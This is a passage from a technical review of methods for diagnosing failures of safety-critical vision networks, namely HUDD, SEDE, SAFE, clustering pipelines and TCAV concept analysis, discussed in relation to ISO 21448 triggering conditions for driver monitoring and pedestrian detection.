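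To pass, a cluster also had to match a cause that the researchers had already thought of. The test therefore measures how well HUDD recovers known factors, and some of the clusters that failed it are more interesting for finding unknown ones. In the two remaining head-pose clusters, the faces had visible white teeth. The training images showed no teeth, and Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the bright patch confused the network in grey-scale pictures. Teeth are a small factor, but they were not on the researchers' list and the simulator had no setting for them. They remain a candidate condition because the researchers did not remove the teeth and run the network again.

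One gaze cluster exposed an insufficiency of specification. The network had to choose among eight directions, such as top left or bottom centre, but none was straight ahead, so eyes looking straight into the camera had no correct class. The network labelled some of these images "top centre", and gave the same wrong label to eyes whose gaze was near the boundary between top centre and top right. HUDD put the two kinds of error into different clusters, whereas grouping errors by predicted label would have mixed them. HUDD can also split one cause across several clusters. In the published example, two of the five clusters contain eyes with a barely visible pupil and two contain borderline angles, so the five clusters represent three conditions.

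Fahmy and colleagues also used the clusters to select new training images, choosing unlabelled ones whose maps lay close to a cluster. Retraining on these images raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points. But most of the gain came from having more data. The better of two comparison methods that did not use clusters to choose images came within 0.30 to 2.08 points of HUDD on every network. The retraining results therefore provide little evidence about whether the clusters correspond to real causes.

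### From a cluster to a written rule

An engineer looking through a HUDD cluster may notice that every head is turned but miss that the light always comes from the same side. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues therefore added a stage that describes each cluster automatically, in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022). Their method, SEDE, expresses what a cluster's members have in common as a rule about simulator settings. They connect it to chapter 7 of the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 and use "hazard-triggering events" for what the 2022 edition calls triggering conditions.

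Their introduction gives an example of the kind of rule they want to find: the network misjudges the gaze if the head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the illumination angle is above 45 degrees. Under those conditions, both eyes are barely visible and in shadow. A safety engineer can use such a rule to estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far in that light, which they couldn't do with a folder of similar pictures.

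Real photographs come without simulator settings, so SEDE searches for simulated images that affect the network in the same way. It runs three genetic searches for each HUDD cluster of real failing images. A genetic search combines and mutates the settings of promising images, renders the results and keeps the best.

The first search looks for 25 simulated images that belong to the cluster and differ from each other as much as possible. An image belongs if its LRP map is at least as close to the map of the cluster's most central image as the outermost member's map is. Without this variety, the images could all share a feature that is unrelated to the failure. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of a set in which every person has blue eyes and a head turned by 45 degrees, although eye colour has no effect on the network.

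The second search starts from these images and, for each one, looks for a close neighbour that belongs to the cluster and makes the network fail. For each failing image, the third search looks for a close neighbour that the network gets right. These pairs show where the failures begin. The following invented images show how this could produce the rule about head and light.

| Head turned by | Illumination angle | Eye colour | Network's answer |
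|---|---|---|---|
| 64° | 70° | brown | wrong |
| 78° | 48° | blue | wrong |
| 85° | 60° | green | wrong |
| 57° | 68° | blue | correct |
| 76° | 42° | brown | correct |

The first three rows alone show only that failures occur at head turns between 64 and 85 degrees. In the fourth row, the light is nearly the same as in the first but the head is turned slightly less, and the network answers correctly, so the limit for the head lies between 57 and 64 degrees. Similarly, the second and fifth rows place the limit for the light between 42 and 48 degrees. Brown and blue eyes appear among both the wrong and the correct answers, so eye colour is not a candidate condition.

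A rule-learning algorithm called PART draws these lines. It builds a decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most images into a rule, sets those images aside and repeats the process with the rest. In a sample of its output, the first rule predicts an error when the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees. A later rule predicts an error when the head is turned by 30 degrees or more and tilted by more than 60 degrees.

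PART leaves out any setting that doesn't help to separate failing from passing images. These images are similar by design, so both kinds may share a condition that matters, such as a head turned upwards. SEDE therefore adds back every setting that PART left out, with the range it covered in the failing images. This can restore an important condition, but it weakens the result as an explanation because it also brings in coincidences. If the failing images, of which there are at most 25, all happened to show people aged between 30 and 45, the rule would include that age range without any evidence that age mattered.

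### How well the rules held

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks that monitor drivers. Two classify head pose and the third locates facial landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. The tests used no road images because the project had no industrial case involving them. The simulators had 13 and 23 settings, which is manageable for a single face in front of a camera, but a street scene needs settings for the weather, the road, the light and every relevant object.

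Both head-pose networks used the same public collection of real images, in which only two people sat close enough to the camera to resemble a driver. One person's images were used for training and the other's for testing, so each network's roughly 240 failures all came from 500 pictures of one person.

HUDD sorted the failures of the three networks into 31 clusters, and SEDE produced a usable rule for 26 of them. For four of the others, the first search found no simulated image that belonged to the cluster. For the fifth, it found images but none that made the network fail, possibly because the real photographs showed jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. Rules can only contain factors built into the simulator, so they leave out the unlisted factors that are hardest to find by other means. The five remaining clusters might deserve an engineer's attention first, because an image the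 simulator can't reproduce may contain something nobody thought to include. Fahmy and colleagues, however, attribute the four unmatched clusters more generally to limited control over the simulator.

To check the rules, they generated 500 new images for each rule, choosing settings at random within its limits. They then compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on random simulated images.

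| Network | Random images | Inside the rules: lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% | 50.0% | 79.8% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% | 49.2% | 66.6% |
| Facial landmarks | 43.2% | 2.0% | 26.0% | 39.2% |

The headline figure of "up to 80%" is a difference in percentage points and comes from the largest drop, from 87.0% to 6.2%. The difference from random images was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 rules, but the rules vary greatly in usefulness. The network fails almost every time under the best rule but is still right four times out of five under the weakest head-pose rule, so that rule must leave out something important or include too much. The landmark network already failed on more than half of all simulated faces, so its rules distinguish regions with high failure rates from regions with even higher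 ones.

All of these images are simulated. The experiment shows that SEDE can mark out regions of the simulator where the network fails, but not that a person would recognise the condition from the original photographs in those images. The simulated images are linked to the photographs by the similarity of their LRP maps. On average, the simulated images were 80.7%, 54.6% and 24.9% closer to the centre of their clusters than random failing images were, and the last figure is for the landmark network. Since the search was designed to minimise this distance, the figures mainly confirm that the search worked.

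Retraining is a better check because the retrained model is tested on real images. Fahmy and colleagues generated 50 new images per rule, added them to the training data and measured accuracy on the real test images. For comparison, they also retrained with the same number of random simulated images, and with simulated images that HUDD selected because they were close to the clusters.

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD selection | SEDE |
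|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |

SEDE gained up to 18.65 points and beat the better alternative by 6 to 10 points each time, a much clearer lead than HUDD's in the earlier study. If the rules had described only quirks of the simulator, training on them would hardly have helped with photographs. The gains may still be smaller for new drivers, because the clusters came from failures in the same test set that measured the improvement, and Fahmy and colleagues also used that set to pick the best of three retrained networks. For head pose, the method therefore learned from one person's failures and was tested on the same person.

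The method is also slow. The three searches for a single cluster took about 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the more detailed one, which takes 100 seconds to render an image.

### Counting highlighted features in road images

Kolb (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) for Object Detection Error Analysis in Automated Driving*, turns the maps into words and counts the words instead of clustering the maps. The work is a master's thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, with advisers from the research institute Fraunhofer IGD and from Porsche.

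The procedure generates attribution maps for images with a certain type of error and for images without errors. The language model Gemini then names the features that the maps highlight. The procedure sorts these names into a hierarchy and counts them, producing one frequency table for errors and another for correct results. A feature that appears much more often in one table than in the other is worth investigating.

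Failures must be compared with correct results, because a feature that is common in failures may be just as common in successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maps highlight road markings in 140 of 200 images with a missed pedestrian and in 138 of 200 images with a detected one. A pole beside the pedestrian, highlighted in 60 of the misses and 20 of the detections, is much more informative than the road markings, despite being less common. HUDD clusters only failures, so it doesn't make this comparison. If all the images in a HUDD cluster show a turned head, the engineer still doesn't know how many turned heads the network handled correctly.

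Feature counts are unreliable when there are few failures. With only 20 images in each group, the pole would appear in 6 misses and 2 detections, and a gap that large arises by chance almost one time in four. Kolb found that the counts became more reliable as the number of errors of a type increased. Testing many features also produces false leads. If a hundred features have no effect, about five will still pass the usual 5% significance threshold.

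Kolb compared five types of error and found features whose frequencies differed significantly. For one type, checking these features manually led to a concrete cause. In the same thesis, Kolb also trained a second model to predict the detector's mistakes and used the maps to explain that model instead of the detector. There were too few examples of each error type, so the second model memorised its training data without learning any underlying causes. Safety-relevant errors of a well-trained detector are rare by definition, so other models trained to predict them are likely to have the same problem.

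The thesis concludes that the maps narrow the search to suspicious features but cannot show on their own whether or how a feature causes the error. One confirmed cause from five error types is a modest result, but it is more direct evidence for road perception than HUDD or SEDE provide, because the errors came from object detectors in driving scenes.

Using a language model also changes which conditions can be found. SEDE can describe a cluster only in terms of its simulator's settings, while Gemini can name anything it recognises in a highlighted region, including objects that nobody listed in advance. It can also name them wrongly, as VISLIX did with the teddy bear. Gemini also depends on the map to highlight something, so fog or darkness may never be counted.

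### What the engineer still decides

In 2020, Fahmy and colleagues wrote that inspecting the clusters requires no particular skills. They supplied animations that show 100 images of a cluster in a minute, to make common features easier to notice. Two years later, when they introduced SEDE, they described the same step as error-prone because it depends on the engineer's ability to interpret the images. The second assessment is more convincing, because almost any five photographs of faces have something in common, and a person told that they share a cause will tend to find one. Researchers could test this by mixing real clusters with random groups of failures and checking whether engineers name causes for both. The HUDD study left user studies to future work.

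The algorithm treats all clusters alike, but naming them matters because the remedy depends on what each one represents. Among the gaze clusters, those with borderline angles called for more training images of that kind. Those with eyes looking straight ahead required a new output class, because retraining with the old labels would not have fixed the errors. A cluster of improbable face positions indicated a flaw in the simulator rather than a hazard. *HUDD* (2022), a paper on the software tool, adds that a borderline case may also suggest a different countermeasure, such as a second camera at another angle.

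SEDE and Kolb's procedure automate part of the naming but require other work from people. For SEDE, somebody has to build a simulator with the right settings and decide what counts as a failure; IEE's engineers set the limit for the landmark network at an average error of four pixels. In Kolb's procedure, a person has to examine the suspicious features. None of the three methods estimates whether an error would lead to hazardous behaviour, so a cluster of 500 harmless errors looks more important than a cluster of five missed pedestrians until an engineer sorts them by consequence.

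Later tools from Luxembourg automate more of the grouping and no longer use attribution maps, but they still leave the diagnosis to engineers. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), which introduced a tool named SAFE, notes that comparing maps takes a lot of computation when layers have thousands of neurons and there are hundreds of failures. SAFE instead describes each failing image by features from a network already trained on general images. In *ClusterXplain*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) extend this approach to 36 combinations of feature extraction, dimensionality reduction and clustering algorithm, and report high accuracy in identifying the scenarios in which a network fails. These features describe what an image looks like rather than what the failing network responded to. If they group failures as well as LRP maps do, the maps are unnecessary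 at this stage.

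## Do attribution maps group failures better than plain image features?

The Luxembourg group has compared attribution maps with plain image features twice, and the image features did better in most of the tests. HUDD, which uses the maps, groups failing images by how much each neuron contributed to the failing network's output. SAFE groups them by appearance, using a separate network trained on everyday photographs. The maps might be expected to work better, because only they contain information about the failing network. SAFE would group two similar pictures of turned heads even if the network got them wrong for different reasons.

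### Grouping by appearance alone

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, designed SAFE for companies that buy a finished network and cannot modify it. It needs only the failing images:

1. Shrink each image to 224 × 224 pixels and pass it through VGG-16, a network trained on the general photo collection ImageNet. Ignore its answer and keep 512 values from one of its last layers, which describe shapes, textures and objects.
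2. Reduce these to 256 values with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images differ most.
3. Group the images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for crowded regions. An image with enough neighbours within a set distance becomes a core point. Core points within reach of each other form a cluster together with their neighbours, and DBSCAN discards isolated images as noise.
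4. Give the clusters to an engineer, as in HUDD.

SAFE matched or beat HUDD on the test for plausible causes. On the gaze network, 86% of clusters passed with either method. SAFE's pass rate was 100% for open or closed eyes and 90% for head pose, compared with HUDD's 57% and 88%. SAFE's clusters also matched more of the simulator values at which the researchers expected errors, with 92%, 64% and 80% for the three networks, compared with HUDD's 71%, 50% and 60%. (SAFE's figures are medians over ten trainings of each network, whereas HUDD was too slow to repeat.) *SAFE* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) reports that clustering took about three minutes, compared with 16 to 65 minutes for HUDD.

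The 2022 study also tested whether people can tell what the images in a cluster have in common. Nineteen doctoral students each looked at 5 images from one cluster, 10 from another and 15 from a third, and ticked the common feature on a checklist. They were right 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, and the gap between 89% and 74% is three people. Attaoui and colleagues conclude that five images per cluster are enough, as the HUDD study had assumed.

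But the checklist consisted of causes the researchers already expected, plus "none of the above". Recognising a listed cause is easier than thinking of an unlisted one. The study also had no random groups of failures as a control.

### Ninety-nine pipelines on the same failures

SAFE differs from HUDD in its clustering algorithm as well as its features, so the 2022 comparison doesn't show which of the two made the difference. To separate them, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, ran 99 combinations, or pipelines, on the same failures. They varied three components:

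- **Features.** Eight options come from four general image networks, each used either as trained on ImageNet or after fine-tuning, which means further training on images from the task. The other three are HUDD's maps of an internal layer, LRP maps of the input pixels, and the output of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them.
- **Dimensionality reduction.** The options are none, PCA, or UMAP, which places the images on a plane so that each stays near those most like it.
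- **Clustering.** The options are DBSCAN, its variant HDBSCAN, or K-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

HUDD's own hierarchical clustering did poorly in a preliminary test, so the researchers dropped it. The study therefore compares HUDD's maps with other features but doesn't test HUDD as originally published.

Real failures rarely come with a known cause, so the researchers created failures by altering images that a network had processed correctly. They used four alterations for all six networks: noise, blur, darkening, and scaling, which shrinks the image and surrounds it with black. They used additional alterations for two of the networks.

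| Network | Images | Additional causes | Altered images per cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | simulated | none | 80 |
| Open or closed eyes | simulated | none | 20 |
| Head pose | simulated | mask, hand, sunglasses, eyeglasses | 90 |
| Rear-seat occupancy | simulated | unfamiliar object, such as a washing machine | 30 |
| Steering angle | real roads | none | 90 |
| Car position | real roads | none | 90 |

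This makes 29 pairs of network and cause. The researchers also mixed in ordinary failures from each network, as many as there were images for one cause, and measured two properties of the resulting clusters.

*Purity* is the share of a cluster's images that have its most common injected cause. If a cluster of 20 images contains 15 darkened ones, 3 blurred ones and 2 ordinary failures, its purity is 15/20, or 75%. Clusters without any altered images don't count. *Coverage* is the share of injected causes that each make up at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster. The cluster in the example would not cover darkness.

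Pipelines that produce many small clusters tend to score higher on purity, since three images are more likely to share a cause than thirty. Neither measure penalises a pipeline for splitting one cause into a dozen clusters.

### General features gave purer clusters

Pipelines that used general image networks without fine-tuning had a median purity of 80% and a maximum of 96%. Pipelines that used either kind of map or the autoencoder had a median of 65% and a maximum of 70%. The complete results in the paper's appendix give lower figures for this second group, a median of 52% and a maximum of 65%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. General features have clearly higher purity on either set of figures.

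Comparing the medians of whole groups still mixes the effects of the features and the clustering. The table shows averages over the six networks when only the features change and UMAP and DBSCAN stay fixed.

| Features | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, general | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16, general | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Inception-V3, general | 90.7% | 100% |
| Xception, general | 88.8% | 90.0% |
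| HUDD's maps of an internal layer | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Autoencoder | 62.9% | 54.6% |
| LRP maps of the input pixels | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | 40.4% | 16.7% |

This is the most direct evidence on the question, because all eight pipelines processed the same failures with the same two algorithms. The weakest general network scored more than 25 points higher than HUDD's maps in purity and 13 points higher in coverage.

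The best pipelines leave engineers with many clusters to inspect. The one Attaoui and colleagues recommend, which combines VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN, spread the 28 causes it covered over 174 clusters, about six per cause. They estimate that it saves 91% of the inspection work, but they count inspecting a cluster as the same effort as inspecting one image. An engineer who viewed five images per cluster, as in their user study, would view up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, which saves only about 56%.

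### Conditions that change every pixel

According to Attaoui and colleagues, the maps are weak because they record which pixels drove the output, whereas noise, blur, darkness and scaling affect the whole image. Suppose two images show blurred faces, one with a shadow on the mouth and the other with a shadow on the eyes. The network may respond to different pixels in each, so the maps differ and the images end up in separate clusters, although blur caused both failures.

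If this explanation is right, it matters for SOTIF because darkness, fog and the loss of contrast in low sun change most or all of an image. Maps of failures in fog might highlight a pedestrian's legs in one image and a parked van in another, so the failures would be split across several clusters and an engineer would have to notice the fog in each. By contrast, a hand over a driver's mouth changes the image in one place, so maps of many such failures could be similar. Glare can add a local bright patch and also reduce contrast over a wider area. The study did not inject fog or glare, so the reasoning about them is by analogy with its results for darkness.

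The study's figures support the explanation only weakly. Of the 29 pairs of network and cause, 24 involve one of the four whole-image alterations, and the study does not break down its results by type. On the four networks that received only whole-image causes, HUDD's maps with UMAP and DBSCAN covered 13 of 16 causes, including all four for gaze direction and all four for car position. The maps therefore produced at least one nearly pure cluster for most whole-image conditions, alongside many mixed ones. Average purity was also about the same on these four networks (63%) as on the two that also had local causes (64%). If the maps worked better for local causes, purity should have been higher on those two, although the head-pose network had eight causes to separate instead of four, which makes high purity harder to reach.

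The poor results after fine-tuning suggest another possible explanation. The researchers fine-tuned the general networks on ordinary task images without the injected conditions, and they think the networks lost features that distinguish those conditions. The networks under test were also trained without those conditions, so their maps may lack the same information. If so, maps would be least useful for conditions that developers had not foreseen, whether local or not. Researchers could test this by adding dark or blurred images to a network's training data and checking whether its maps then group the remaining failures in the dark more cleanly.

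### Failures that nobody injected

Maps did much better on the networks' ordinary failures. For the gaze, eye and head-pose networks, the researchers could use simulator settings to assign failures to likely causes, as in the HUDD study. HUDD's maps with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity of all 99 pipelines (92%) and covered 91% of the causes. The recommended VGG-16 pipeline had 87% purity and covered all of them.

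Attaoui and colleagues still prefer VGG-16, because missing a hazardous condition is worse than having slightly mixed clusters. Their choice is reasonable, but the difference in coverage is less firm than it looks, because this test counted a cluster as covering whichever cause was most common among its images, without applying the 90% minimum. The good result for maps also makes sense, since gaze-direction errors probably depend on where the pupil is, which a map can capture. An engineer with access to the network could run both pipelines and compare the clusters.

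This test left out failures that the researchers could not assign to a cause on their list. That excluded 8% of the failures for gaze direction, 44% for open or closed eyes and 45% for head pose. Some may have come from combinations of light and head position that cast an odd shadow, which no single simulator setting controls. These unexplained failures are the most relevant to finding causes that aren't on the list, and the study doesn't show how well either kind of pipeline groups them.

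The paper also contains a ranking that gives the same HUDD pipeline 99% purity and 96% coverage on injected causes. The ranking averages only the gaze, eye and head-pose networks, but this does not explain why its purity is higher than the 63% for all six. The appendix gives purities of 69.6%, 58.7% and 68.3% for these three networks, which average 65.5%, and an average coverage of 75%.

The two sets of purity figures can't both have been calculated by the same rule. The ranking may count only clusters in which one cause has a majority, as the paper does in its experiment on rare causes, but the paper doesn't say so. The lower figures are more credible as a measure of all clusters because they are given for each network and agree better with the 70% maximum in the main text. If the ranking's figures were right, attribution maps would be nearly as good as general features on these three networks.

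### How rare a cause can be

The main comparison used the same number of images for each cause, but causes are never so evenly balanced in real failures. The researchers therefore assembled 60 more sets of failures in which the share of each cause varied at random. They called a cause infrequent if it made up less than 18% of a set. They tested eight pipelines that had done well before, none of which used attribution maps.

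The VGG-16 pipeline covered 100% of the frequent causes and 85% of the infrequent ones, and its average purity fell from 100% to 94%. Coverage for a pipeline with ResNet-50, UMAP and K-means fell from 77% to 34%. DBSCAN handled infrequent causes better because it can form clusters of very different sizes, whereas K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size and spreads the images of a small group across neighbouring clusters. The VGG-16 pipeline still covered over 90% of causes on average when they each accounted for 5% to 20% of the failures, but no pipeline did well on causes that accounted for less than 5%.

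Each cause with a share below 5% had only 2 to 18 images in a set, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a small share from that of a small number. The difference matters because collecting more recordings increases the number of examples but usually not their share. DBSCAN needs a minimum number of neighbours to form a cluster, and SAFE set that minimum at nine for one head-pose run. With the same setting, DBSCAN would probably discard five similar failures with an unlisted cause, so engineers should look through the discarded images as well as the clusters.

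All of these percentages are shares of the failures, not of driving time. Suppose a detector processes a million images and fails on 1,000 of them under ordinary conditions. Another condition appears in 100 images and makes the detector fail on half of them. It is present in 0.01% of the images but causes nearly 5% of the failures. A condition that is very rare on the road can therefore be common enough among the failures for clustering to find it, if it causes failures far more often than ordinary conditions do.

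### From cabin cameras to the road

Four of the six networks process simulated images of people or seats inside a car. The other two use real road images, but the researchers added the noise, blur, darkness and scaling with software. Darkening every pixel by the same factor imitates night only crudely, because headlights, street lamps and reflections keep parts of a real night scene bright.

Two of the alterations, noise and scaling, also fit SOTIF poorly. Attaoui and colleagues attribute noise mainly to a defective camera or a disturbed connection, and scaling to a misconfigured or malfunctioning camera. Most of these problems are faults in the sense of ISO 26262, whereas SOTIF concerns conditions under which a fault-free system fails. Noise and scaling account for 12 of the 29 pairs of network and cause.

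No test involved a missed object. The car-position network counted as failing when it reported at least one car more than 10 pixels from its true position, and the steering network doesn't detect objects at all. SAFE could be applied to missed pedestrians, because it needs only the images and not a detection. The researchers also tested every network on its own, not as part of a vehicle.

General features may also lose some of their advantage on street scenes, because a missed pedestrian occupies only a small part of a road image, while a face fills most of a cropped portrait. Shrinking a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel image to VGG-16's input size would reduce a 30 × 80 pixel pedestrian to less than 4 pixels wide and 17 high. Clusters of such images could reflect the buildings and the road more than the person. Cropping around the pedestrian would preserve the detail, but it could also remove the cause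 of the miss, such as a low sun.

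## Can concept analysis name the condition behind a failure?

Engineers must name what a cluster of failing images has in common before they can list it as a triggering condition. In concept analysis, they look for this shared feature among the patterns in the network's activations. If the pattern for "wet road" is strong when the detector misses pedestrians and weak when it finds them, wet roads become a candidate condition. Engineers can start from a list of concepts and look for each one in the network (supervised analysis), or extract recurring patterns first and name them afterwards (unsupervised analysis).

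### A direction for glare

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the standard supervised method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It treats the activations of a layer as the coordinates of a point, so a layer with 500 neurons places every image somewhere in a 500-dimensional space. Images that share a property often lie on the same side of that space. The method works as follows:

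1. Collect images that show the concept and random images for comparison. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 images of a concept.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. With two neurons its boundary is a straight line, and with more neurons it is a flat surface.
4. Take the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the concept images. This is the concept vector, v.
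5. For each image of a class, calculate how fast the class score h changes when the activations a move along v. This sensitivity is S = ∇h(a) · v, where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how strongly the score reacts to each neuron.
6. Work out the share of images for which S is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Two images with glare produce the activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two images without glare produce (1, 3) and (2, 4). The line where both neurons are equally active separates the two pairs, and the unit vector perpendicular to it, pointing towards the glare images, is v = (0.71, −0.71). For one backlit pedestrian, the "person" score has the gradient (−0.5, 0.3). The sensitivity S is then 0.71 × (−0.5) + (−0.71) × 0.3 = −0.57, so a step of 0.1 towards glare lowers the score by about 0.057. For another pedestrian, the gradient is (0.2, −0.1), which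 gives S = +0.21. If S is positive for only 2 of 10 pedestrians, the TCAV score is 0.2, which means that a small step towards glare usually lowers the "person" score.

S can be negative, unlike the values in a D-RISE map, and a concept vector can represent conditions such as fog that affect the whole image. But whoever chose the example images also chose the vector's name, and the vector may represent something else that those images share. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. If most of the wet-road examples were taken at night, the "wet road" vector may mainly represent darkness.

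A linear classifier can also produce a vector from two random sets of images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This test rejected the concept "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer of an image classifier. However, a small effect can still pass easily, such as an average score of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2 over 500 runs. The TCAV score also ignores the size of S. S itself describes only the effect of a tiny step in the activations, whereas real glare may change them a lot.

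The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment with a known answer. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and varied how often the captions were correct. Tests on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched those results. When 50 people looked at attribution maps for two of the networks, they identified the more important of the two cues only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The comparison gives TCAV an advantage, though, because the researchers had chosen the two possible answers, picture and caption, as the concepts to test.

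TCAV also came close to explaining a systematic error in a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The network often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the network's output for mild disease was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. A doctor who saw the result wanted the network to give that sign less weight in mild cases. The explanation is plausible, but it came from a list of signs that doctors already use.

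### From missed pedestrians to a ranked list

In a SOTIF analysis, developers would compare missed pedestrians with detected ones. They would record the activations for both groups, check which side of each concept's boundary each image is on, and rank the concepts by how much the groups differ. For the top concepts, they would calculate S for the "person" score. The numbers in the following table are invented.

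| Concept | Present in misses | Present in detections | Average S for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on the road | 45% | 15% | −0.40 |
| Umbrella | 30% | 12% | −0.01 |
| Lane marking | 70% | 69% | +0.02 |
| Leg | 35% | 80% | +0.60 |

Reflections are more common in the misses and lower the score, so they are a good candidate condition. Umbrellas are also more common in the misses but barely change the score, so they may only accompany rain. The largest difference is for legs, which the network did not detect in most of the missed pedestrians. This difference is the least helpful because it describes the miss without giving its cause. Glare, a parked car or a long coat could all have hidden the legs.

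This is a problem for existing work on detectors, much of which uses body parts as concepts. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021), which extended concept analysis to the detector Mask R-CNN, chose them to check whether a pedestrian detector's behaviour is logically plausible. Body parts suit that purpose better than a search for triggering conditions.

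### Concept vectors in object detectors

Anyone who acts on such a ranking needs to know that a second run would produce the same vectors. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), most of them at the supplier Continental, tested this on three detectors in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*. They adapted TCAV to start from the class score of a single box. For a missed object, they used the candidate that best fit the true box, chosen from those the detector had before it discarded any. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that a well-placed candidate is usually available.

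Mikriukov and colleagues trained each concept vector 15 times and multiplied two measures. One is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different runs, which is 1 if they all point the same way. The other is the F1 score, which measures how well the vectors distinguish the concept from other concepts. For the detector YOLOv5, the product reached 0.915 in the best layer when they averaged each filter's activations over all positions in the image. The best product was 0.626 when they kept both the filters and the positions, and 0.399 when they kept only the positions. Averaging over positions also gave high products for Faster R-CNN (0.882) and SSD (0.909).

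Averaged activations, unlike HUDD's maps, don't depend on where a pedestrian stands in the image. But averaging can dilute the signal from small objects. A pedestrian of 30 × 80 pixels covers only about 0.1% of a 1,920 × 1,080 image, so averages over the whole image should work better for lighting and weather than for distant pedestrians.

The experiment also used fairly easy concepts, namely heads, torsos and legs cut from pictures of people who covered at least 20,000 pixels and pasted onto random noise. The distant pedestrian in the example covers 2,400 pixels. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 images per concept, which a team could collect for wet roads but perhaps not for a rare object seen three times.

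The sign of S was also stable. They compared ordinary gradients with gradients averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image, for 2,136 combinations of box and concept. At least 91% of the signs agreed in every YOLOv5 layer they tested. These experiments show that developers can reliably measure concept vectors in a detector, but they don't test whether a concept explains a miss.

They also cover only single images. In their review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note that concepts involving movement or several sensors remain largely unexplored. In their example, a system could use movement to tell a real pedestrian from a person pictured in an advertisement on a truck. This gap matters for SOTIF because a dangerous miss usually lasts for many frames.

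### A checker that needs to find an arm or a wheel

Concepts can also serve as a check while the vehicle is driving. A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether each concept on a fixed list is present, then derives the class from those predictions alone. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model of this kind to check a detector's output. For the image inside each detection box, the model predicts which of five parts of a person (head, arm, torso, leg, hand) and five parts of a car (wheel, window, headlight, door, licence plate) are present. If the detector reports a person and the checker's class differs, the checker raises an alarm.

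The checker receives only the boxes that the detector reports, so it can catch false positives but not missed pedestrians. False positives matter because a car that brakes for an object that isn't there may be hit from behind. According to Keser and colleagues, the checker recognised invented objects in driving images without retraining, and false positives in general after training on a few examples. However, its concept scores explain its own decision, not why the detector reported the object.

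Their robustness test shows a difficulty for concept analysis in general. They added artificial weather and lighting to test pictures of people, and compared a standard concept bottleneck model with one that first passes the image through an edge filter, which removes most of the effect of colour and lighting.

| Test pictures of people | Standard model | With edge filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.3% | 87.4% |
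| Brightened | 33.9% | 85.7% |
| Fog | 34.6% | 84.7% |
| Snow | 35.3% | 65.4% |

The standard model recognised nearly nine in ten people in clear pictures and about a third of them in fog. Concept vectors learned from clear pictures could fail in the same way. If an engineer then compared misses in fog with detections in clear weather, "leg" would appear absent from the misses even where the detector had responded to the legs. The edge filter largely solves the problem for the checker by discarding information about light, but an engineer would need that information to name glare or darkness as the condition.

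### Concepts that nobody put on the list

The main objection to supervised concept analysis is that it finds only what someone thought to look for. A team that never considered reflections would not collect pictures of them, so TCAV could not test their effect. TCAV can measure the unknown effect of a factor the team has already listed, but it cannot identify new factors. Even for listed factors the benefit is limited, because a team that has labelled its images for glare can directly compare miss rates with and without it. TCAV adds a test of whether the network's score reacts to the glare.

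Unsupervised analysis is meant to answer this objection by extracting patterns from the activations before anyone names them. *CRAFT* (2022) uses factorisation to look for a small set of directions whose combinations reproduce the activations of many images. Suppose four images produce the activations (4, 1), (8, 2), (1, 3) and (5, 4). Two directions, (4, 1) and (1, 3), can describe all four. The first and third activations are the directions themselves, the second is twice (4, 1), and the fourth is the sum of the two directions.

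CRAFT requires non-negative activations, which many networks guarantee. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), CRAFT can split a concept into more specific ones, estimate how much each concept contributes to the output, and draw a separate attribution map for each.

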